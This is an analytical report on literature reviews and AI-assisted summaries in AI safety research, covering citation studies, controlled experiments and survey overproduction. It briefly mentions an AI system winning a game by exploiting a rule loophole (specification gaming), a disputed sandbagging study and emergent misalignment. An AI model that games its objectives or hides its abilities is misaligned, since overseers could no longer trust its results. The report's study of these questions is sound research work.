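Oderinwale suggests that distillation projects measure how long people spend on an explanation and how much their understanding improves. AISafety.info is well placed to do this, because the team already planned to show visitors different versions of the site and compare how they responded. If the team also asked visitors one or two questions about what they had read, it could learn which version people understood better, though only among those who answered.

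## Literature reviews: what they cover, who uses them and what they change

A literature review can tell readers who else has worked on an idea and whether later results contradict it, which even a good explanation of the idea may not. Technical AI safety already has quite a few reviews, whose writers had different readers in mind and chose what to include in different ways.

### Reviews for different readers

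*AI Alignment* (Ji et al., 2023), first a preprint and now published in ACM Computing Surveys, is one of the broadest reviews. Ji and colleagues say it covers "almost all major research agendas" in alignment. They divide the subject into forward alignment, which means training a system to behave as people intend, and backward alignment, which means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. The results of these checks then inform the next round of training. A student who knows this scheme can use it to organize most of what they read later.

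The breadth was deliberate, but it leaves less room for each topic. Ji and colleagues also proposed their own goals for alignment (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), so readers have another set of categories to match up with everyone else's.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is narrower and mostly about future work. The safety organisation Apollo Research compiled it for the funder Schmidt Sciences from the views of nearly 30 authors. Sharkey and colleagues go through the steps of reverse-engineering a network, starting with how to break it into parts, and explain what current methods can't do at each one. For example, the methods for finding better units of study than individual neurons lack solid theoretical foundations. The review is more useful for choosing a project than for learning which findings are secure.

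Which works the paper covers depends on what its authors know and care about. Atticus Geiger was one of them, so the paper was unlikely to overlook his work on causal abstraction, which Redwood Research's post had missed. A disclaimer says that the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual author's views, so readers can't tell how many authors agree with a particular claim.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers much of the same research for beginners, such as new doctoral students. It is organized by the question a researcher wants to answer. Most surveys of the subject are organized by technique, which is awkward for readers who don't yet know what the techniques are for. For researchers who want to know whether a model represents a particular property of a text, the review gives a procedure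 for testing that, for instance with a probe. For those who don't know what to look for, it suggests methods such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that nobody specified in advance. Worked cases show how earlier studies followed these procedures.

The beginners' guide also tries to correct the neglect of older work that Saphra and Wiegreffe found in popular tutorials. Rai and colleagues apply the term "mechanistic" to any work that describes a model's internals. They tell readers about complaints that the field rediscovers earlier findings, and they urge researchers to draw on related work from outside the field. Sharkey and colleagues use a narrower definition, limited to the mechanisms that let a network generalise.

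*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series from the research group Arb Research, is closer to a directory. It is organised by research agenda, meaning a loose group of papers and people with similar aims or methods. A typical entry describes an agenda in a sentence or two, explains how it is supposed to make AI safer, and lists some of the people involved and the year's papers and posts. On the review's website, the entry for weak-to-strong generalisation (using weaker models to supervise stronger ones) also estimates that the equivalent of two to 20 full-time people work on it. The range is wide, but a newcomer can at least see that the area is small and whom to contact.

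Arb Research says it processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. It collected over 2,000 links and included about 700 in the review (800, according to the review's introduction). It left out policy, misuse and several other subjects, used only public information, and admits that it mostly captured work that was already easy to describe. The review probably misses early ideas that nobody has turned into a paper or a clear post.

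The team spent about two hours on each of the review's roughly 80 entries, counting both companies and agendas. This comes to about 160 hours, or 14 minutes for each link, which is enough time to find out what a paper is about but not to check its results. The team warns readers that it doesn't specialise in most of these areas and that they should ask the researchers themselves for reliable information.

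None of these four is strictly a systematic review, which states its rules so that someone else can repeat the search and find much the same papers. Arb Research comes closest, because it publishes its data and software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review of peer-reviewed safety papers has stricter rules, but they excluded the forums and most preprints. A team that wants to include the field's informal work has to rely more on its own judgement.

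The reviews also overlap a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues list nine earlier reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics, seven of them from 2024. When a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI posted *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* (2025), a commenter replied that their group had done something similar the year before and had linked to various older taxonomies. Some of this repetition is reasonable, since a doctoral student and a funder need different things. But a newcomer may now need a guide to the reviews. People who write new ones could save readers time by explaining how theirs differs from the others, as Rai and colleagues do in a short table.

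### Why a revised review costs more

The reviews go out of date at different speeds. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* covers work up to 30 November 2025, so it has nothing from 2026. It lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, which it calls a new agenda. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Anyone relying on the 2023 version of Ji and colleagues' survey would have missed all 17 outputs.

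Explanations of methods tend to last longer. Rai and colleagues give a full account of the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that uses a model's own output stage to show which words it favours partway through its calculations. A list of open problems becomes misleading when somebody solves one of them or when researchers stop thinking it matters. Pragmatic interpretability, which gives up on complete reverse engineering, already has its own entry in the 2025 shallow review, though with only three outputs. If it grows, some of the problems in Sharkey and colleagues' list may seem less urgent, even if nobody has solved them.

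A team can move on after finishing a one-off review, but if it promises to revise the review, it has to search again, screen everything new and check whether the earlier text is still true. Some agendas will have died, and the shallow review lists these in a "graveyard". New agendas may not fit the old categories, so the team may have to reorganise entries whose content has hardly changed. Returning readers also need a list of changes, or they have to reread the whole review. Since the field publishes more every year, each revision involves more screening than the last.

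If the first edition takes 160 hours and each annual revision takes 100, the team will have spent 560 hours after four revisions, three and a half times as long as a single review takes. A revision still saves time overall if 200 readers each save more than half an hour by having the newer version. But someone has to keep doing the work, as with Distill and AISafety.info.

One of the people behind the shallow review told a commenter that they were thinking of replacing the annual edition with continuous updates, and would discuss it "once we've recovered". Continuous updates would spread the work over the year and let readers see a new agenda sooner, but the work would then continue without a break.

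Some ways of keeping a review current take less work. Rai and colleagues revised their survey in October 2025, over a year after posting it, and also have a separate list of papers on the software site GitHub. Adding a paper to a list takes minutes because nobody has to rewrite an argument. The list can stay current while the explanations change more slowly, but a beginner can't tell from it whether a new paper has made part of the explanation wrong.

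Automation can also reduce the work of producing a review, but it introduces errors. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the company's entry in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder URL. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The review team told another reader that it had written the review entirely itself and had noted the specific ways it used language models. A wrong title on a working link does little harm, but a made-up critique could put people off a line of research for no reason. AE Studio noticed the errors because it knew its own work, but a newcomer would have had no way to notice them.

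### What happens to the papers in a review

The best observational evidence on the effects of reviews comes from outside AI. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied whether a paper gains or loses citations after a review cites it. They used data on 5.9 million articles published between 1990 and 2016 in 1,155 journals, mostly in the natural and health sciences. The only reviews they counted were articles in the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to summarise a subject.

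Citations to a typical paper peak about five years after publication and then decline, so a simple comparison of citations before and after a review would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland therefore estimated a separate citation curve for each paper and looked for a break in it after the review. They controlled for the paper's journal, subject and length, and for how often other authors cited it alongside works that reviews had covered. They excluded citations from the reviews themselves. Because the full calculation was too large, they ran it on a sample of 144,097 articles with at least ten years of data.

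McMahan and McFarland estimate that an average paper receives about 11% fewer citations each year after a review cites it. They think this estimate of the loss may be too low because most papers in the sample were never cited by a review. Among those that were, the median predicted loss was nearly 40% of annual citations.

(They also say that a paper loses about 30% after its third review. Their model counts reviews on a logarithmic scale, however, and on that scale the average effect works out at about 21%.)

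About 30% of reviewed papers had a predicted gain in citations, but citations more than doubled for only about one in eight of these. To find out which papers gain, McMahan and McFarland looked at co-citation, which is when a later article cites two papers together. For the papers cited in each review, they compared the pattern of co-citations in the seven years before the review with the pattern in the seven years after.

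Before a review, the papers usually formed several tight clusters, each with its own specialists. Afterwards, the clusters loosened and more of the co-citations involved a few central papers, often ones that had already connected different clusters. For example, a 1997 review covered traditional models of the atmosphere and three approaches to modelling climate change together with its economic and political effects. In the following years, authors cited the atmospheric papers less often together and more often with a few papers that linked the approaches.

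A review can make a field simpler and also draw attention away from most of the work in it. An author who once cited six specialist papers can now cite the review, or the one paper it presented as the best example. Outsiders can understand the subject and see connections that the specialists may have missed. But the details of the other five papers, and any disagreements among them, become easier to overlook. In *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations*, a post about the study, McMahan (2021) adds that reviewers' choices are opinionated and could reinforce existing barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race. He also finds it hard to imagine making sense of a growing literature without reviews.

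A fall in citations isn't necessarily bad for readers. If a review explains a result well enough, most people don't need the original, as may have happened with Shah's newsletter. But readers are worse off if the review is wrong, or if it leaves out a detail that a later researcher needs and doesn't know to look for.

The evidence that reviews cause these changes is good but not conclusive. Reviewers may choose papers at the height of their popularity, and a smooth curve might not fully capture how quickly attention falls afterwards. For the network results, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles elsewhere that had similar reference lists. With matching, the effect on clustering was about a third as large as without it, which suggests that much of the loosening would have happened anyway. The remaining differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation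 or less.

They also repeated the analysis excluding articles that cited the review, and the results hardly changed. They take this to mean that a review influences people who never cite it. It could also mean that something else was changing the field at the same time, and that the invited reviewer had noticed it.

### Whether the same would happen in AI safety

According to McMahan and McFarland, Annual Reviews articles tend to cover young subjects made up of separate clusters. In AI safety, interpretability fits that description well, with its mechanistic and language-processing communities. A respected review could plausibly bring such clusters together and make a few of the papers that connect them famous.

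The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI safety. Many of the matched articles were also reviews, so the network comparison mainly measures how much more an Annual Reviews article does than an ordinary review. McMahan and McFarland conclude that the authority of these journals matters, and that publishing a summary isn't enough. AI safety has no equivalent journal. The open-problems paper may come closest to having that authority because of its long list of well-known authors, but a postdoc's taxonomy on a forum lacks it.

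The data also poorly reflect how the field publishes, because they come from journals and include no forum posts, while AI researchers publish mostly at conferences. Papers lose citations to reviews partly because authors have limited room for references and cite one review in place of many papers. Forum writers can add as many links as they like, but they have no referee to tell them to cite the original, so they might be even quicker to link to a summary.

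The type of review probably matters too. A reviewer who writes a narrative about a subject has to focus on a few papers. Arb Research lists about 700 links under 80 headings without saying which are the most important, so its list may spread attention more evenly. It could still draw attention away from the work it leaves out, including most of the 2,000 links Arb started with.

A similar study of AI safety would have to count links between posts as well as citations between papers. It would also have to use periods much shorter than seven years, since the open-problems paper came out only in 2025. Until someone does such a study, McMahan and McFarland's result is a reason to expect AI safety reviews to concentrate attention, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

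### What citation counts leave out

Little is known about who uses AI safety reviews. One reader of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* said it helps them understand the layout of the field a bit better every year. Review writers also read each other's work. Sharkey and colleagues cite the beginners' guide, and Arb Research refers readers to the open-problems paper for a stronger way of organising interpretability. Citation counts are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a review saved anyone time.

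A review's citation count can misrepresent how much people use it. Some researchers use a review to find the paper they need and cite only that paper, and others cite the review without reading it. Policymakers and beginners may never publish anything that could cite it.

Citations are even worse at showing whether a review prevented duplication. Suppose a researcher plans a 12-week project, finds in a review that someone has already done it, and works on something else. The review has saved 12 weeks, but the abandoned project produces no paper that could cite it. If the researcher misses the review and repeats the work, the review isn't cited either, so a count of zero can't distinguish the two cases.

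A fall in citations to the original papers is ambiguous too, because it could mean that readers are learning the results more quickly from the review or that they have stopped learning them. To tell which, someone would have to ask researchers what they had planned before they read a review and what they did afterwards. Arb Research could put a short question on its website asking whether visitors had found earlier work that changed their plans. Only people willing to respond would answer, but their answers would at least be about whether reviews change what researchers plan to do.

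### Searching mainstream research for safety results

The reviews mostly collect work that its authors regard as safety or interpretability research. One proposal is to also search mainstream AI papers systematically for results that matter to safety, even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. An early example of such a result comes from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built to discover useful strategies. In 1981 and 1982 it won the American championship of a space-battle game by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Safety researchers now call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designer didn't intend.

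The main claimed benefit is time, because researchers can start on a safety problem noticed in an ordinary engineering paper before it appears in a more dangerous system. Such a search could also bring in evidence for or against the safety community's predictions, and ideas from people who don't share its assumptions. There is some precedent in materials science, where Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) found that a language model trained on old abstracts could pick out later discoveries.

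The time experts need to find each useful paper depends on how rare such papers are. Suppose that 100 papers in 100,000 contain an overlooked safety result, and that software finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Experts would then have to read 2,088 papers, of which 1,998 would contain no such result. At half an hour each, this takes 1,044 hours, or nearly 12 hours for each useful paper. That might be worthwhile if one of the 90 revealed a serious new problem, but not if researchers already knew about most of them. Experts also have limited time, and many would rather do their own research.

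Crowdsourcing would give the reading to people with more time, but they would probably send in many bad suggestions, and an expert would still have to check them. Language models were a weak option when the proposal was new, partly because they had trouble with complex ideas. They are now much better, and Silva and Oduro have used them to classify almost 70,000 papers. But deciding whether an abstract is about safety is easier than noticing a safety result in a paper about something else, where it may appear only in a remark about a strange failure.

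Nobody seems to have tried the full version, so its benefits are untested. A small test would take fairly few resources. Someone could mix old papers that safety researchers came to value only years later with ordinary papers from the same period, then count how many of the valued papers the software finds and how many ordinary ones it wrongly flags. The software would have to work without knowledge of later developments, which is difficult with a language model trained on the later literature.

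A researcher can also search for one idea at a time. Before developing a new way to probe a neural network, they could ask an AI model to look for similar methods under other names in language processing, statistics or neuroscience. They would know what they were looking for, so they could quickly dismiss most false matches.

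## Controlled tests of explanations and summaries by people and by AI systems

It is hard to tell what a review or a course has changed, because reviewers tend to choose papers that are already attracting attention and courses admit people who are already interested. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random which explanations appear or which readers get a summary. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the explanation or summary, or from chance, and researchers can estimate how likely chance alone is to produce such a difference.

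### Publishing half of a set of Wikipedia articles

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether a free explanation affects later research. They took chemistry topics from the syllabuses and textbooks of universities such as Harvard and Cambridge and checked which ones Wikipedia lacked. It covered 93% of the topics for advanced undergraduates, but only 47% of those for master's students. They paid PhD students $100 an article to write about 43 missing topics, at around 240 words each. In January 2015 they published a random half of the articles and held back the rest as a control group.

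Scientists almost never cite Wikipedia, so counting citations would miss most of its influence. Thompson and Hanley instead compared wording, using cosine similarity. Suppose we count only the words "chiral", "reagent" and "yield". A Wikipedia article uses them 2, 1 and 0 times, and an earlier paper uses them 1, 0 and 2 times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 2. We then divide by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √5 for each, so the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. If a later paper uses the words 2, 0 and 1 times, its similarity to the article is 0.8, so the wording has moved closer. The real calculation covers far more words and gives rarer ones more weight.

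The researchers compared chemistry papers from the six months before the articles went online with papers from a six-month period starting three months after. The later papers were 0.08 percentage points less similar to the held-back articles than the earlier papers were, because the language of chemistry was drifting anyway, but 0.04 points more similar to the published articles. The difference of 0.12 points is equivalent to changing about one in 830 of the meaningful words in a paper, or about five words in a typical paper. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one word in 2,100 to one in 530.

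A five-word change is tiny, but it applies to tens of thousands of papers on average. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each $100 article changed about 400,000 words in total, and that Wikipedia spreads knowledge around 2,000 times more cheaply than traditional methods such as conference travel. They offer this only as a rough calculation, which assumes that papers from other publishers changed as much as those they studied and that a borrowed word of background is worth as much as a word about a new discovery.

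The effect appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but not clearly in methods sections. So the articles probably changed how chemists described their work, and may not have changed which experiments they ran. But the estimate for methods sections is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on introductions, and chemists may have planned most of these experiments before the articles appeared. Similar wording doesn't prove better understanding. Papers close to the published articles received neither more nor fewer citations than papers close to the held-back ones.

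Works listed as references in the published articles received about 21% more citations than those in the held-back articles, but the standard error was larger than the estimate, so this could easily be chance. If the increase is real, it is the opposite of McMahan and McFarland's finding that reviews usually reduce citations to the papers they cover. This may be because an author can cite a review in place of the original papers, but universities tell people not to cite Wikipedia, so someone who learns of a result there has to cite the original.

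Thompson and Hanley also ran a trial in econometrics, where the estimated effect was in the same direction as in chemistry but not statistically significant. They commissioned 45 articles and published about half of them in November 2015. Each got only about 100 views a month, compared with over 4,400 for the chemistry articles. They reported this trial in an appendix and left it out of the main analysis, so their main result comes from only one of the two fields they tested.

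This matters for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment in AI safety. AISafety.info, for example, could have published a random half of its many drafts first. But even if each of the site's 15,000 monthly visitors in 2023 had read two of its 280 answers, an average answer would have had only about 107 readers a month, much like the econometrics articles. A trial that looked for changes in the wording of later papers would probably have found nothing, whether or not the answers helped readers. Testing the readers directly would make more sense.

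### Learning from a chatbot instead of a search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, on how asking a chatbot instead of searching the web affects learning.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several controlled tests. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote their advice. The ChatGPT group spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into the advice. Their texts were also shorter and more alike.

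A chatbot may also give different facts from a search engine, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary readers again did worse. In a further experiment, participants wrote advice on a healthier lifestyle after reading either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, and 1,501 people then rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians. Adding live web links to the summaries didn't remove the disadvantage.

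Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people learn by finding sources and putting them together, and a summary does that work for them. This complicates Olah and Carter's idea of research debt, which treats the reader's effort as something to reduce. If some of that effort is how people learn, sparing readers all of it also means they learn less. The same could be true of a distillation written by a person. The experiments compared AI summaries with web searches, so they don't show whether a human explanation of the same length would have done any better.

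They also don't show which method teaches more per hour, because the summary readers stopped sooner. Someone who learns 70% as much in half the time has learned faster. That suits a researcher deciding which of ten papers to read, but not one about to build on one of those papers. The participants' pay also did not depend on the quality of their advice. A newcomer with a project to finish might read a summary more carefully or check more of its sources.

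Trials in education are more favourable to AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines randomised trials, including 12 that compared students who used a learning aid based on a language model with students who didn't (955 students in total). Students with the aid scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on theoretical knowledge, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large harm (−0.81) to a very large benefit (1.88), and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects on achievement, with important caveats.

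These findings may not conflict with Melumad and Yun's. A learning aid can make students do some of the work by setting exercises and correcting mistakes, whereas they can read a summary passively. The results also depend on what researchers measure. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported a large rise in engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. If the researchers had relied only on the questionnaire, they would have reached the wrong conclusion. ARENA's skill ratings are also self-reported, so they could mislead in the same way.

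People can also use AI and search engines together. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students using AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then using a search engine to check facts and revise the answer. This would suit newcomers to AI safety, who often don't know which terms to search for.

### What drops out of an AI summary

A summary can be easy to learn from and still be wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, testing the latest in March 2025. Most summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest covered 100 full articles. The study was a controlled comparison of texts, with no readers to assign at random.

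Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader than the original. It can drop the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, turning "the drug reduced pain" into "the drug reduces pain". It can also turn a description into a recommendation. Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had at least one of these broad conclusions. The table shows how many summaries had one when the researchers only asked for a summary and when they also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

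| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Five of the six models did worse when the prompt asked for accuracy. A reader who added that instruction would probably have trusted the result more, even though it was usually worse.

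For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, which overstates the difference because it treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the AI summaries would have one, which is less than twice the experts' rate.

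They also report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions where the originals had 20. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, which was just enough for a statistically significant difference. With only 100 summaries from each model, the study can't reliably tell the two apart.

Peters and Chin-Yee reported that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but summaries by ChatGPT-4.5 contained far fewer broad conclusions than those by the earlier ChatGPT-4o. AI companies have since released several generations of models, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the newer ones. The test is still useful because anyone can run the same abstracts through a current model and count again.

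A broad conclusion isn't always an error. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and didn't check whether the evidence justified a wider claim. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Someone choosing a treatment wants to know what the drug does now, so the present tense may be what they need. However, readers can interpret the same sentence differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and describe the interpretations as misaligned.

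A summary of AI safety research can leave out the detail that people disagree about. For example, the sandbagging study that Summerfield and colleagues criticise could be summarised as "Language models hide their abilities", but that would omit the researchers' instruction to answer incorrectly, which the dispute is about.

*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* puts this into a formula. The value of a synthesis of length L is

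V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

The value of a summary can be written as V = R × U / C, where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can safely act on it, and C is the attention needed to read it, in minutes. Shortening a text usually reduces C proportionally more than R, so V rises. But U drops sharply once the text is too short to state the conditions under which its claims are true. With invented numbers, a three-page summary with R = 0.8, U = 1 and C = 20 has V = 0.04. A paragraph with R = 0.3, U = 1 and C = 2 has V = 0.15. A slogan that takes 15 seconds to read, with R = 0.1 and U = 0.05, has V = 0.02. The most useful summary is therefore the shortest one that still includes the conditions, and its length will vary from paper to paper.

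### Literature reviews written by AI

An AI system that writes a literature review usually searches a database, chooses papers by their titles and abstracts, drafts an outline, and then writes each part from those papers, adding citations. Each step can introduce different errors, which later steps often can't correct. For example, if the search misses an important paper because the paper uses another field's terminology, the writing step won't recover it.

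Researchers score AI-written texts in several ways, and tend to find that they read well but contain little analysis. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists assessed an AI-written review of cross-education, in which training one arm or leg also strengthens the other. The system had gathered the existing data, but its conclusions mostly repeated well-known mechanisms without connecting them to the number, type or quality of the studies it had found. A reader would have learned what people in the field generally believe, but not how much evidence supports it.

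*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* compared AI answers to background questions with those in published reviews. The average match was 2.86 on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (a good match). The AI answers were easier to read and gave more general background, while the published answers were more relevant and more nuanced. Only one of the models could give scientific citations. Systems that search the literature before they write should do much better on citations, so that finding will probably go out of date first.

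An AI review that shares few references with a human review isn't necessarily at fault, because human reviews also differ from each other. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, sampled computer science surveys on similar topics and found that, before 2022, two surveys shared less than 40% of their references. An AI review that shared 40% of its references with an expert's would therefore be about as close as another expert's. Asking specialists whether the missing papers mattered, and whether each citation supports its sentence, would be more informative than measuring the overlap.

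### More surveys than anyone can read

The title of Lin and colleagues' paper refers to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so many requests that real users can't get through. Lin and colleagues think AI-written surveys, which were supposed to help researchers cope with too many papers, are now so numerous that they overwhelm researchers in the same way.

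Lin and colleagues collected 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 whose titles included a word such as "survey", "review" or "overview". The number grew every year, and faster from around 2022. They also counted authors who had posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators, and found more of them each year. When the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, became popular, more than five reviews of it appeared in about a month.

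The evidence that AI wrote these surveys is weaker than the evidence that there are too many. Lin and colleagues used three detectors, which estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Scores on all three grew faster after 2022, when ChatGPT came out. But scores on two of them had already risen by 16% and 23% between 2020 and 2021, which ChatGPT can't have caused. The detectors must also be responding to something else, such as a change in subject or style. Authors who ask AI to correct their English may get a high score for a survey they researched themselves.

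Another sign is that surveys on the same topic have become more alike. In Lin and colleagues' samples, the share of references that two surveys had in common rose from under 40% before 2022 to over 60% afterwards. They suggest this is because a language model tends to cite the same prominent papers whenever someone asks about a topic. But they also say that AI surveys often miss influential works and cite obscure ones, which doesn't fit that explanation well, although different systems may have different faults. The samples were small (one had ten surveys), and surveys of a very new topic will share references anyway because there is little else to cite.

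If the surveys really are converging, that is a problem for newcomers even when each survey is accurate, because someone who reads three of them to get different views of a subject may find the same view in all three. Lin and colleagues also worry that students will assume that a topic with many surveys has nothing left to discover, and that the surveys will start citing each other and so look more authoritative than they are.

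In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This should keep out most quickly generated surveys, but it also delays good ones. The broad alignment survey by Ji and colleagues circulated as a preprint before a journal published it, and under the new rule its first readers would have had to wait. The rule may affect AI safety more than other fields because so many of its researchers avoid peer review. Their reviews may end up on forums and company websites instead, where they are harder to find.

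Lin and colleagues want authors to disclose how they used AI, and reviewers to reject surveys that only list papers. They would use detectors to decide which submissions need a closer look, but would not reject any on the score alone. They also propose a journal for surveys, with an award for the best one, to encourage good ones. Distill's experience suggests that a new journal may not be enough.

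Their most ambitious idea is to replace most surveys with one shared, continuously updated page per topic. An AI system would look for new papers every day and add a short summary of each within hours. Experts would then correct the summaries, reorganise the categories and settle disagreements, with a public record of every change. Authors could cite a dated copy of the page. The AI system would take over the search for new papers, which is the dullest part of revising a review. But the page would still need experts who keep contributing, which most of the Alignment Newsletter's contributors didn't, and an AI system that adds entries every few hours would give them more to check than a person writing once a week.

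### Whether cheap explanation clears the debt

The hopeful position follows from Olah and Carter's model. In the earlier example, a careful explanation took 20 extra hours to write and needed 20 readers to be worthwhile. If an author with an AI assistant could write it in two extra hours, two readers would be enough. For a paper with 11 readers, careful writing would go from a net loss of nine hours to a net saving of nine. Most papers in a small field have few readers, so this would make it worthwhile to explain a lot of work that nobody has had time to explain.

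Readers can also get their own explanations without waiting for the author. A lawyer and a mathematician could each ask for a version of the same paper with examples they already understand, and no human distiller would have time to write both. This also avoids the public good problem, because the person who makes the effort is the one who benefits.

The opposing argument is that AI also makes papers easier to produce. If AI halved the time it takes to understand a paper but tripled the number of papers, keeping up would take 50% more time. AI reduces total reading time only if the number of papers grows by a smaller factor than the reading time per paper shrinks. By Silva and Oduro's count, the yearly number of safety papers at leading conferences grew about 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, so halving the reading time per paper would have offset only a small part of that growth.

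Some of this disagreement disappears when private explanations are considered separately from published ones. A chatbot's explanation of a paper gives nobody else more to read if the person who asked for it keeps it private, but if they post it as a survey, everyone who searches for the topic has to decide whether to open it. Lin and colleagues point out that a survey has little value if it offers only the general summary that a researcher could already get from ChatGPT. By that standard, there is least reason to publish the texts that are easiest to generate.

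When a chatbot explains a paper to one reader in private, nobody else can correct its mistakes. AE Studio could warn other readers about the apparently invented critique in the 2025 shallow review because the review was public. A chatbot could make the same mistake in a hundred separate conversations without anyone finding out. Private summaries also take longer to check. If 100 readers each take ten minutes to check their own, the total is almost 17 hours, and the paper's author could check one shared summary in much less time. So there is still a good case for publishing some AI-assisted explanations, provided that someone who knows the work has checked them and they replace several weaker texts.

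AI also helps more with some forms of research debt than with others. It can add a worked example to a badly written paper and identify where two communities use different words for one idea. It helps less with ideas that nobody has written down properly, because a summary can only draw on the published version. It also cannot decide what "frontier model" should mean in a law. If every reader has a tool that translates between competing terms, researchers may feel less pressure to agree on one.

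To test part of the dispute on AI safety papers, researchers could take several recent ones and randomly give each participant the original, an AI summary or a human explanation checked by the author. They would record how long people spent reading, then ask about details that summaries tend to lose, such as which model the experiment used and what instructions it had. Including the human explanation would also show whether the disadvantage that Melumad and Yun found is specific to AI summaries or applies to summaries in general. With about 100 people per version, the test would usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the scores. Given how many people apply to MATS, researchers should be able to find 300 participants with some interest in the subject.
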